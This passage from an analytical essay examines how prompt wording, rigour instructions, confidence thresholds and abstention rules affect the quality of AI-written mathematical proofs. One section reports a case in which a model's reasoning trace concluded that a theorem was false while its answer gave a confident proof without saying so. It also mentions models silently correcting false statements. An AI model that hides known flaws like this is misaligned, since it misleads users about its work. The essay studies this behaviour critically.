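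Of the three results, only Gemini's therefore suggests that a model can identify a problem when asked but not otherwise. Gemini still may not have detected the falsehood while writing its proofs, since it may have first looked for a counterexample when asked. This distinction matters little to someone writing a prompt, because the question helped either way.

### Problems that the trace notes and the proof omits

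A reasoning trace can show more directly that a model found a problem and didn't report it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes an example, which Taucher (2025) quoted in *System card* on a forum for Lean users. Given a complex theorem-proving problem, Claude Opus 4 concluded in its trace that the theorem couldn't be true, but its final response gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. A single example can't show how often this happens.

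Indirect evidence suggests that the behaviour isn't confined to one model. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with too little information. The models could recognise the flaws but still didn't decline to answer. However, a problem with missing information differs from a gap in a proof, and a model that can recognise a flaw may not have noted it in its trace. The silent corrections in *BrokenMath* also suggest that models sometimes notice a false statement without telling the user, unless they misread it as the true theorem.

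There is therefore much less evidence for unreported gaps than for undetected ones. A proof can also be unsound even when its trace contains no stated doubt. Arcuschin and colleagues found models taking shortcuts with no acknowledgment anywhere in their reasoning, and they recommend using traces to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify correct ones.

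## Does telling a model to be rigorous improve its proofs?

The prompts in most of the proof tests described so far included instructions to be rigorous or to justify steps. These instructions ranged from a single adjective to a page of rules.

### The wording in use

For the USAMO 2025 problems, Petrov and colleagues asked each model for a thorough answer that included every step. They told the models that human judges would grade it, and warned: "Do not skip important steps, as this will reduce your grade." Dekoninck and colleagues wrote a longer list of rules for the Open Proof Corpus. The first is "You are creating a proof, not a proof outline", and it is followed by a warning that judges will assume the model can't explain whatever it leaves unexplained. They also forbade skipping computations and warned that citing a result too obscure for something like a Wikipedia page would get a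 grade of zero. The prompts for First Proof's first batch included a request for "a rigorous and complete answer".

*Beyond Benchmarks* prints the prompts that MathArena used for later contests. MathArena reused the Open Proof Corpus rules almost word for word for two university contests in 2025, the Putnam and the IMC. It dropped some of the rules for a third, Miklós Schweitzer, and reduced the instructions to one line for USAMO 2026: "Generate a rigorous proof for the following problem".

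| Prompt | Asks for every step | Restricts citations | Mentions graders or grades | Asks the model to state doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open Proof Corpus, Putnam 2025, IMC 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miklós Schweitzer 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| USAMO 2026 | Only through the word "rigorous" | No | No | No |

These instructions did not prevent gaps. o3-mini labelled crucial steps "trivial" even though Petrov and colleagues had told it not to skip any. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro left the decisive step unsupported on five of First Proof's ten problems in June 2026, although its prompt asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. The instructions may still have reduced the number of gaps, but only a run of the same models without the instructions can show that.

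Comparing different years doesn't answer the question either, because both the models and the problems changed. The best model in the USAMO 2025 test earned 30% of the points with a paragraph of instructions, and GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% on the 2026 problems with one line. This shows only that a strong model doesn't need a long rigour instruction.

The same one-line request for a "rigorous" proof also produced very different levels of detail from different models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs clear, precise and well structured. The open model Qwen3.5-397B often wrote proofs that were too short and omitted important details, while GLM 5, also open, was often so wordy that its paragraphs were hard to follow.

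Habits from training can also be stronger than a prompt. Developers often train models to put a final answer in a box so that a program can find it. In the USAMO 2025 test, many models did this although the prompt hadn't asked for it and most of the problems had no final answer to box. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly deduced that every even k works but then boxed only the number 2. On MathArena's answer-only contests, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never boxed its answer, however detailed the instruction, so the team had to add a second prompt asking it to reformat.

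### Four prompts on the same 200 problems

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly on their 200 proof problems. They used three models from the first half of 2025: Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro (from ByteDance), o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model tried every problem once with each of four prompts:

- **No instruction:** only the problem itself.
- **Checking:** write a draft, check the logic of each step, correct any errors, and repeat until the answer seems free of errors.
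- **Rigour:** make every step completely rigorous, don't rely on intuition, diagrams or the word "obvious", and prove any non-trivial theorem instead of just using it.
- **Both:** the checking and rigour instructions together.

The three longer prompts also told the model to respect any limits in the problem on what knowledge a proof could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each proof was completely correct. The last row of the table is a simple average over the models.

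| Model | No instruction | Checking | Rigour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Average | 27.5% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 30.0% |

With the rigour instruction alone, Doubao gained 3.5 points, o4-mini barely changed and DeepSeek-R1 lost 4.5. On average the instruction made almost no difference.

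Each percentage comes from only 200 attempts, so chance could produce differences of this size. If one treats the two Doubao runs as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.245 × 0.755/200 + 0.28 × 0.72/200) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the effect on Doubao could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 12. The largest gain in the table (Doubao with both instructions) and the largest loss (DeepSeek-R1 with the rigour instruction) are both 4.5 points, about one standard error.

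Pooling the three models narrows the range. The average effect of the rigour instruction is −0.5 points, with a rough 95% interval from −5.5 to 4.5. This is fairly good evidence against a large average benefit for these models, but the instruction could still help or harm slightly on average.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the request for rigour, because the same prompt told models to prove the theorems they used. Guo and colleagues added that instruction after noticing that their judge often marked a proof as incomplete for using a non-trivial theorem. In the earlier example about divisibility by 11, a model that followed the instruction would have added a line proving the fact the judge objected to: 10 and −1 leave the same remainder on division by 11, and so do their matching powers, because multiplying one by 10 and the other by −1 keeps the remainders equal. The proof might then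 have passed, although a competent reader could have supplied that line anyway.

The demand could lower the score when a proof relies on a deeper standard theorem. A model that could have cited the theorem correctly now has to prove it, and a mistake in the extra proof makes the whole answer wrong. The average in the table may therefore combine gains on some problems with losses on others.

The choice of judge affected the scores far more than the prompt. When Guo and colleagues had other models regrade the proofs written without instructions, Doubao's accuracy rose from 24.5% under Gemini to 37.0% under DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% under Doubao-1.6-thinking-pro. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 56.5% and 65.5% under the same two judges. Gemini graded the proofs from all four prompts, so all were subject to its strict grading. But a prompt designed around the flaws Gemini flags might show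 a different effect under a judge that doesn't flag them.

### Why the best scores overstate the gain

Guo and colleagues also report a "Best" score for each model. They split the problems into 52 from junior high school, 88 from senior high school and 60 from university, took the highest of the four accuracies at each level, and combined them. The Best scores are 31.5% for Doubao, 27.0% for o4-mini and 42.0% for DeepSeek-R1, which are 7, 6 and 5 points higher than without instructions. They interpret these gains as a sign of untapped potential.

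Picking the highest score after seeing the results would produce a gain even if the prompts were all equally good. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each problem, whichever prompt it gets. It would solve 13 of the 52 junior high problems on average, with a standard deviation of √(52 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 3.1. The highest of four such counts is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 3.2 problems. The same calculation gives gains of 4.2 problems at the senior high level and 3.5 at university level. The total is about 11 problems out of 200, or 5.4 percentage points.

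The "Best" score is higher than the average of the four prompts by 5.1 points for Doubao, 4.6 for o4-mini and 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1, so selecting the highest score could account for most or all of these gains. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect of chance, because all four prompts used the same problems. Very easy and very hard problems give the same result almost every time, so luck changes the scores less.

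At the senior high level, DeepSeek-R1 did best with the prompt that had no instruction. To get the "Best" score, a user would have to know in advance which prompt suits each model at each level. Choosing the prompts on half of the problems and testing them on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

The prompt with both instructions had the highest score in six of the nine combinations of model and level, which is harder to attribute to selection. If all four prompts were equally good, one of them would win that often only about 4% of the time. Nobody thought of this test until the results were in, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes the combined prompt a sensible candidate for a larger experiment. The combined prompt's average gain was 2.5 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2.6 to 7.6.

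When Guo and colleagues published the study at a conference in July 2026, they kept their more cautious conclusion that directly prompting models to reflect on specific faults is not enough.

### A test that could settle the question

Each model tried the same problems with each prompt, so a better analysis would compare the results problem by problem. It would count only the problems whose result changed, because problems that a model solved both times or failed both times don't help show which prompt is better. If the instruction has no effect, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

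Doubao solved seven more problems with the rigour instruction than without it, but the overall accuracies don't determine how many individual results changed. If the instruction had gained eight problems and lost one, the split would be below the usual 5% threshold, because equally likely gains and losses would produce one at least that uneven in 20 of 512 cases, or 3.9% of the time. With nine gains and two losses, the figure is 6.5%, and it rises with each additional pair of one gain and one loss. Models often give different answers when they repeat the same prompt, so many more than nine results probably changed.

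A rough formula gives the number of problems that a paired test needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × s / g²,

where s is the share of problems whose result changes and g is the true gain. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. If 20% of the results change and the true gain is 5 points, n = 7.85 × 0.2/0.05² = 628 problems. Without pairing, the test would need about 1,250 different problems for each prompt. Halving the gain to 2.5 points quadruples the requirement to about 2,500 problems. With 200 problems, even a paired test could reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

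Grading errors increase these numbers. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4%. If p is the chance that one person makes a mistake, and mistakes are independent, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. Mistakes at that rate in both directions shrink a real gain of 5 points to a measured gain of 4.5, which raises the requirement from 628 problems to at least 775.

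The two prompts should differ only in the request for rigour. Both should state the same citation rules and grading standard, because a difference in that information might otherwise explain a gain. Several attempts with each prompt would show how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. The graders should not know which prompt produced a proof, and they should count gaps separately from other errors, because a rigour instruction might turn a proof with an unexplained step into one with an explicit mistake. Both proofs would fail, but a reader would find the explicit mistake more easily.

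Such an experiment is feasible for competition problems. Trying each of two prompts once on 775 problems would produce 1,550 proofs. The Open Proof Corpus contains about three times as many (5,062), and its 13 judges took four weeks to grade them. Finding suitable problems for current models is harder. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026 in *Beyond Benchmarks*, so better wording could add at most 1.8 points there. Testing the strongest models would require much harder problems, whose proofs take specialists far longer to grade.

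### Step-by-step prompts, threats and expert roles

Many users give more general encouragement, such as telling a model to think step by step. The phrase became popular before developers trained models to reason at length on their own, and it can make newer models perform worse. When MathArena first tested Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, the model scored well below the results Google had reported. It failed some fairly easy problems while doing well on harder ones. The team traced the problem to the phrase "think step by step" in its own prompt, which made the model stop reasoning too early. Performance improved significantly after they removed it.

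*Beyond Benchmarks* gives no figures for this improvement, and the team doesn't know why the phrase had that effect. A phrase may change how long a model reasons, which can alter the result even if its standard for a complete proof stays the same. A good test of a rigour instruction would therefore record how long the model reasons under each prompt.

The prompts for the Open Proof Corpus and USAMO 2025 contain a mild threat, a warning of lower grades for missing steps. Unlike a threat to switch the model off, this warning also describes how graders will treat an unexplained step. If a prompt with the warning led to better proofs, researchers would still need to test a version that states the standard without the threat to find out which part helped.

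Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 shortlist problem in more than 15 solutions, despite the warning of a zero grade for obscure citations. Dekoninck and colleagues refined their wording in pilot tests, which can reveal a confusing sentence but were too small to measure a gain of a few points.

Expert roles are common in prompts for model judges. Petrov and colleagues addressed their two judges as "an expert mathematician" and gave each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. Both still graded more generously than the human graders. Averaged over the eleven models in the USAMO 2025 test, the human graders gave 4.6 points out of 42, while o4-mini gave 9.4 and o3-mini gave 18.7. Both judges had the same role and instructions, so the difference between them came from the models. The role might still have helped a little, since there was no version without it for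 comparison.

More specific wording can have a clear effect, even on models from 2026. For USAMO 2026, MathArena gave its three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a marking scheme for each problem. The team found that small phrasing problems in these schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. Some early schemes were too rigid and excluded minor variations of valid approaches, and the team had to revise most of the schemes by hand.

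The largest improvement from wording in the previous section also came from a specific instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" far fewer false theorems when told to check each statement first. That instruction names an action with a definite result, whereas "be rigorous" doesn't specify which steps need more work. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison only suggests that specific requests may work better. For proofs, such a request might be to list the hypotheses of every theorem used and show where the proof establishes each one.

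### What theory says about short prompts

A rigour instruction is usually a sentence or two, while a proof can run to many pages, so the instruction's influence might fade as the proof goes on. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their theorems concern text prompts in general, not proofs or rigour specifically.

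A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that product. A prompt helps the model produce y if it lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues define a short prompt as one with at most c·n^d tokens, where n is the length of the answer, c is a constant and d is less than 1. For example, if c = 1 and d = 1/2, a short prompt for a 10,000-token answer has at most 100 tokens.

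They show that for any such c and d, and any tolerance ε, there is a length beyond which

|loss with the prompt − loss without it| / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

A short prompt hardly changes the average loss per token of a sufficiently long answer. A transformer chooses each new token using weighted averages over all the text so far. As the answer grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of that text and has less influence on later tokens.

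A rigour instruction could still help with long proofs despite this result. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient length exists for each model, but that length could be far greater than any real proof. The average effect per token can also be small even when the instruction has a large effect on a few decisive choices. Suppose a model begins a full proof of the hard lemma 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. Once it has begun, its own text can guide the rest, so suppose it continues in the same way in both cases. The total log loss on the careful proof then falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, which is only 0.0009 per token over 5,000 tokens, although the careful proof has become 90 times as likely.

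Another of the theorems uses counting. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, and each prompt can make only a limited number of answers likely, so for every model and question there are some long answers that no short prompt can reliably produce. Those answers might be random strings of symbols, so the theorem doesn't imply that any correct proof is out of reach.

Yu and colleagues show that a prompt can be too long. When it is much longer than the question and answer, the model can become almost equally likely to give the same answer to two different questions of the same length with the same last token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. Their positive results show only that such prompts help certain transformers on certain tasks, which is no reason to think that padding out a rigour instruction would help GPT-6 Astra or any other particular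 model.

Their results on choosing prompts are more relevant to the experiments above. Finding the best prompt for a set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known that works in every case. A prompt that does well on a small set may also do worse on new problems. Their bound on this difference, for every prompt of up to L tokens at once, is

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N,

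where T is the size of the vocabulary, N is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For prompts of up to 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 1.9 million examples to bring the difference down to 5 points.

That number is so large because the bound covers every possible prompt of that length, including nonsense. For four prompts fixed in advance, a standard bound gives a margin of about 11 points on 200 problems. That margin is still larger than every gain in overall accuracy that Guo and colleagues report, including the "Best" scores.

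### Improving only the look of a proof

Telling a model to be rigorous could raise its score by making its proofs look more careful. In the earlier example, X_n equals n when U is below 1/n and 0 otherwise, and a proof claims that the means of X_n converge to 0 "by a standard argument". A model told to be rigorous might instead write: "Step 3. We apply the dominated convergence theorem. Since X_n converges to 0, the means converge to 0." This adds a numbered step and a named theorem, but the claim is still false. The theorem doesn't apply, because no variable with a finite mean dominates the sequence.

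In the version with √n, adding that X_n never exceeds 1/√U, which has mean 2, would really improve the proof, because it supplies the missing condition and a reader can check it. A grader who mainly notices structure and confident wording might give the numbered step as much credit as this bound.

A proof's presentation may affect the score a model judge gives it. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini gave relatively low scores to Flash-Thinking and Grok 3, which often offered several solutions at once or presented them chaotically. It gave its highest score, 23.8 out of 42, to QwQ, whose proofs had earned 1.2 points from the human graders. They suggest that QwQ's simpler attempts were easier for the judge to interpret. That explanation is doubtful, because the same paper describes QwQ's responses as frequently chaotic and barely interpretable.

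The judge o4-mini presents a similar difficulty. On average, it overrated proofs by OpenAI's four models by 8.5 points and proofs by the other seven models by 2.8. Since o4-mini is an OpenAI model, it may favour proofs that resemble its own. But the human graders found that two of the OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-pro, generally wrote clearly, so the judge may have been responding to clear presentation. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

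MathArena tried to remove such influences when it graded USAMO 2026. Before the judges saw a proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote it in a uniform style that the team called "Accurate Writer". It had to use precise, formal language and remove repetition, such as a restatement of the problem. It also had to preserve every claim, justification and mistake at the original level of rigor, and it could not complete an unfinished proof. The team checked by hand that it followed these rules reliably.

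The stated purpose of the rewriting prompt is to test how much writing style biases the graders. *Beyond Benchmarks* instead used the rewritten proofs to make the grading fairer. It did not measure the bias by grading the same proofs in their original and rewritten forms, so how much style affects these graders is unknown.

The same method could show whether a rigour instruction changes the content of proofs. Judges would grade proofs written with and without the instruction, both before and after rewriting. If the instruction raised scores only before rewriting, it probably improved the presentation, but if the gain remained afterwards, it probably led the model to include arguments it would otherwise have omitted. Human referees would still have to check a sample, because a model that rewrites a proof might fill a gap without being asked, and a model judge might accept the same false step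 in either version.

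## What happens when a prompt asks for probabilities or permits an incomplete answer?

A user who doubts that a model can prove a theorem can ask it to assess its confidence. The prompt might ask for a probability after every step, for one probability that the whole proof is correct, or for a proof only if the model's confidence exceeds a stated threshold. Step probabilities could show a reader which step to check first, and a single probability could help the reader decide whether to read the proof. With a threshold, the model decides whether to give a proof and may return nothing.

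No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of these requests on proof quality. An experiment on the request for probabilities would have to give one model the same problems with and without that request. Both prompts should ask for a numbered list of steps, because writing the steps out separately might itself improve a proof.

### From step probabilities to the whole proof

Suppose a proof has 30 steps, all of them load-bearing, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that every step is correct is

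0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

A proof whose steps all look nearly certain would then have about a one-in-four chance of containing an error. For the whole proof to have a 0.95 probability of being correct, each step would need a probability of about 0.998.

Steps are rarely independent, though. A model that misreads a definition at the start may misapply it in ten later steps, so errors tend to occur together. If a proof has 30 steps, each correct with probability 0.99, and the steps are always all right or all wrong, the whole proof is correct with probability 0.99. If no proof ever contains more than one error, the 30 error probabilities of 0.01 add up to 0.30, and the whole proof is correct with probability 0.70. Knowing only the step probabilities therefore puts the probability for the whole proof between 0.70 and 0.99.

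A better prompt asks how likely each step is to be correct, assuming all the earlier steps are correct. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole proof is correct, without assuming that the steps are independent. The result still depends on how accurate the model's estimates are.

Two arguments that depend on the same claim can also make a theorem look better supported than it is. One version of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research system, gave two arguments in its answer to Weinberger's question from First Proof's first batch. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both rested on the same claim about Euler characteristics, which relied on the mistake about infinite spaces described earlier. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is.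 If both need the same claim, and that claim has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that at least one argument is sound can't exceed 80%.

The average of the step probabilities can be misleading too. Take 29 routine steps at 0.999 and one hard step at 0.5, all conditional on the earlier steps. The average is 0.98, but the whole proof has a probability of only

0.999²⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.49.

Adding another 30 routine steps, each with probability 0.999, raises the average to 0.99 but lowers the probability that the whole proof is correct to 0.47. A proof with too little argument for the hard step could therefore have an excellent average, just as it could earn a high step-by-step reward in training. Making the original 29 routine steps completely certain would raise the original proof's probability only from 0.49 to 0.50, whereas raising the hard step to 0.9 would raise it to 0.87. Asking the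 model to identify the least certain step that the proof depends on, and to argue that step more fully, is more useful than asking for an average.

### When submitting pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. Like outcome reward, these benchmarks give 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is a threshold such as 0.75. The instruction also gives the scoring rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

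If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.2 points at t = 0.75 and −1 point at t = 0.9.

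Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks should adopt the rule and state it openly, so that developers no longer gain by training models to bluff. They did not test whether the added instruction improves a model's answers.

With proofs, as in the earlier calculation for DeepSeekMath-V2, the incentive also depends on how many gaps the grader overlooks. Suppose the grader accepts every correct proof and also a share q of the flawed ones. The chance of acceptance is then p + q(1 − p), and submitting pays when this exceeds t, which means

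p > (t − q)/(1 − q).

If t is 0.75 and the grader overlooks 40% of flawed proofs, submitting a proof raises the expected score whenever confidence is above about 58%. If the grader overlooks 75% of them, submitting raises the expected score at any level of confidence.

A model that can't finish a proof can still prove part of the theorem or state which lemma is missing. If such an answer earns c points and the grader catches every error, claiming a complete proof has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence p exceeds t + c(1 − t). With t = 0.5 and 0.4 points for an honest partial proof, the required confidence rises from 50% to 70%. Partial credit for openly incomplete work therefore discourages bluffing even if the penalty for errors stays the same.

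### How models respond to a stated threshold

Tests of threshold prompts have so far used mainly short factual questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored lower than a model that never answers, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct at the lower threshold and fewer than 90% at the higher one.

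Moon's own experiments separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention. They used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

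Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model a candidate answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer under the stated rule. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it, the average was 0.037. (A model that responds gradually would also score well below 1, but not that low.)

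Larger models appear to use the instructed threshold more. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight. These tests did not involve proofs, and none of the models is close to the best of late 2026.

If the results carry over, a prompt for proofs should give the model a set phrase for admitting failure, for example "If you cannot complete the proof, write NO COMPLETE PROOF and state what is missing." In the Open Proof Corpus, models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than making a wrong claim, but they were given no such phrase, and few admitted failure. Moon's 91% is also a reason for caution, because the same models were right on 35–61% of the questions when they had to answer. An instruction that encourages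 abstaining too strongly may suppress correct answers along with wrong ones.

A user could instead ask for a probability, correct it for how often the model was right at that confidence in the past, and then apply the threshold. Moon tried an automatic version, based on the probability a model gave when asked whether its answer was true. It beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the correction came from the same set of questions, but did worse than that line at 0.75 when the correction came from a different trivia collection. A correction learned on olympiad inequalities might likewise fail in topology.

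### How well stated confidence predicts a proof

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. On 12 August 2026, they had the OpenAI model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model chose only problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Eight turned out to have been solved before the forecasts, and five had no suitable statement to prove or refute, which left 87.

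| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solved problems, but the model solved nine. Settling nine open conjectures in three weeks is impressive, but the probabilities were less accurate than a guess of 50% for every problem. Their average squared error was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for the 50% guesses.

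The ranking of the forecasts was more informative than the probabilities themselves. Across all pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. With only nine successes, a rough 95% interval for that figure runs from 52% to 91%. The actual uncertainty is larger because some problems were closely related, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three.

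Even an imperfect ranking can save work. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had assigned a probability of at least 0.75 (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). Attempting only the 17 would have avoided four-fifths of the attempts and more than doubled the success rate, but lost five of the nine solutions.

According to Khaitan and colleagues, much of the overconfidence arose because the model "repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof". For the conjecture with a stated probability of 0.90, for example, it reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it never managed to prove. In the arithmetic above, this is like reporting the probability of the routine steps and leaving out the hard one.

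The models made these forecasts before attempting the proofs, so the results don't show how well a model can rate a finished proof. Selecting only the conjectures a model rates highly also exaggerates its overconfidence, because the selection will include many whose chances it overestimated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that, across a range of general tasks, models were most overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on the easiest. It would therefore be a mistake to take a correction that fits open conjectures, dividing the stated confidence by six, and apply it to a homework proof.

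The results fell far short of the forecasts. For 75 of the 87 problems, the final record lists only partial progress, not a solution. Each claimed solution had to pass a check of its hypotheses, calculations and scope by a separate copy of the model. The model produced answers to 11 of the 92 problems that were still open when it made its forecasts, and nine of those answers settled the intended conjecture. The other two answered the question as written by exploiting a missing condition. In one of them, setting a constant to zero made an equation impose no restriction. The model's claims to have solved a problem, made after the work and a check, were thus much more reliable than its earlier forecasts.

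### Aletheia and Siege

DeepMind designed Aletheia to return nothing when it can't find a solution it rates as reliable. Feng and colleagues explain that experts have limited time for checking, so many researchers would probably accept fewer solved problems for greater accuracy. In February 2026, the team ran two versions without human help on First Proof's first batch of problems. The versions, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, used different Gemini models.

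Both versions returned a proof for the same six problems. On the other four, they either wrote "No solution found" or ran out of time, so not every missing proof reflects a judgement about a proof. In their final assessment, based on expert opinions, Feng and colleagues judged four of Aletheia A's six proofs correct and five of Aletheia B's. If each version had also submitted four wrong proofs, the share of correct proofs would have fallen from 67% to 40% for A and from 83% to 50% for B.

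Feng and colleagues count six problems as solved because at least one version was right on each. People used their own expertise to pick the preferred solution for each problem, so a user with a single run would have had four or five correct solutions. Picking was also difficult. Before the deadline, the team guessed that Aletheia B's answer to Weinberger's question was wrong, and they found that it was correct only after reading it more closely.

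OpenAI instead published attempts at all ten problems in the same batch. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company considered at least five likely to be correct, and experts had rejected one it had been confident in. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model along the way, so the comparison is imperfect, but Aletheia B solved about as many problems and gave readers four fewer proofs to check.

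Aletheia did not always stay silent when its proof was flawed. The team ran each of its drafts through a fixed prompt that asked Gemini 3 Deep Think to check the proof line by line and label it correct, fixable or wrong. This check rejected one draft, Aletheia B's answer to Problem 3, but let through three that experts later faulted. One misread the question, one had inadequate detail, and one was Aletheia A's flawed proof about Euler characteristics, which the check had marked fixable and revised. The system's internal verifier had already removed weaker drafts, so the flawed drafts that remained were probably the hardest to catch.

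Some answers also fit poorly into a choice between a full proof and no answer. Of the seven experts who read Aletheia B's solution to Abouzaid's smoothing question, five accepted it and two considered it incomplete, although Feng and colleagues found that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. The weakest part was the step that joins the smoothed corners along the edges, where the models discussed earlier had also failed. Readers would have learned more from an answer that marked this step as sketchy than from either a confident proof or no answer.

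Anthropic's Siege had a more direct reason to abstain in October 2026, because First Proof's third batch gave bad proofs negative scores. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. In First Proof's results, Siege submitted no proof for five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and solved seven.

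The table shows how each system would score under three penalties if every solution counted as either right or wrong and every blank as zero. First Proof's real scores were averages that could fall between those values. The problems changed between batches, so Aletheia's rows are not comparable with the other two.

| System | Proofs returned | Correct | Share correct | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
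|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A (first batch) | 6 | 4 | 67% | 2 | −2 | −14 |
| Aletheia B (first batch) | 6 | 5 | 83% | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Siege (third batch) | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1 | −3 | −15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (third batch) | 10 | 7 | 70% | 4 | −2 | −20 |

Siege's abstentions didn't make its proofs more trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra's. Of the proofs each system returned, 60% of Siege's were correct and 70% of Astra's, though with so few problems that difference means little. Siege returned two wrong proofs instead of three, but it also solved four fewer problems. It would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong proof were more than four times the credit for a correct one, which corresponds to a threshold above 0.8. First Proof lists Claude Opus 5.5 as Siege's base model, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than their willingness to abstain.

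Siege should be compared with a version of itself that has to answer. If that version would have solved one of the five problems Siege skipped and failed on the other four, abstaining lost Siege one solved problem and spared readers four bad proofs. If it would have solved four, abstaining was a poor choice at any threshold below 0.8. First Proof has published the systems' logs, so experts could grade any drafts Siege left there and measure how many solutions it lost by abstaining.

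## What happens when a prompt asks for formal precision?

An instruction to be rigorous leaves open which steps need more detail. A request for formal precision narrows that choice by prescribing what each part of the proof must contain. The table lists four such requests, from least to most strict.

| Request | What the model has to write | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define every symbol and quantifier | What each letter stands for, and where "for every" and "there is" apply | A precise claim may have no proof |
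| Number the steps and list what each one uses | A reason for each step, with the earlier steps and theorems behind it | A reason may be false |
| Use a half-formal language | Separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof | A person or model still has to judge each module |
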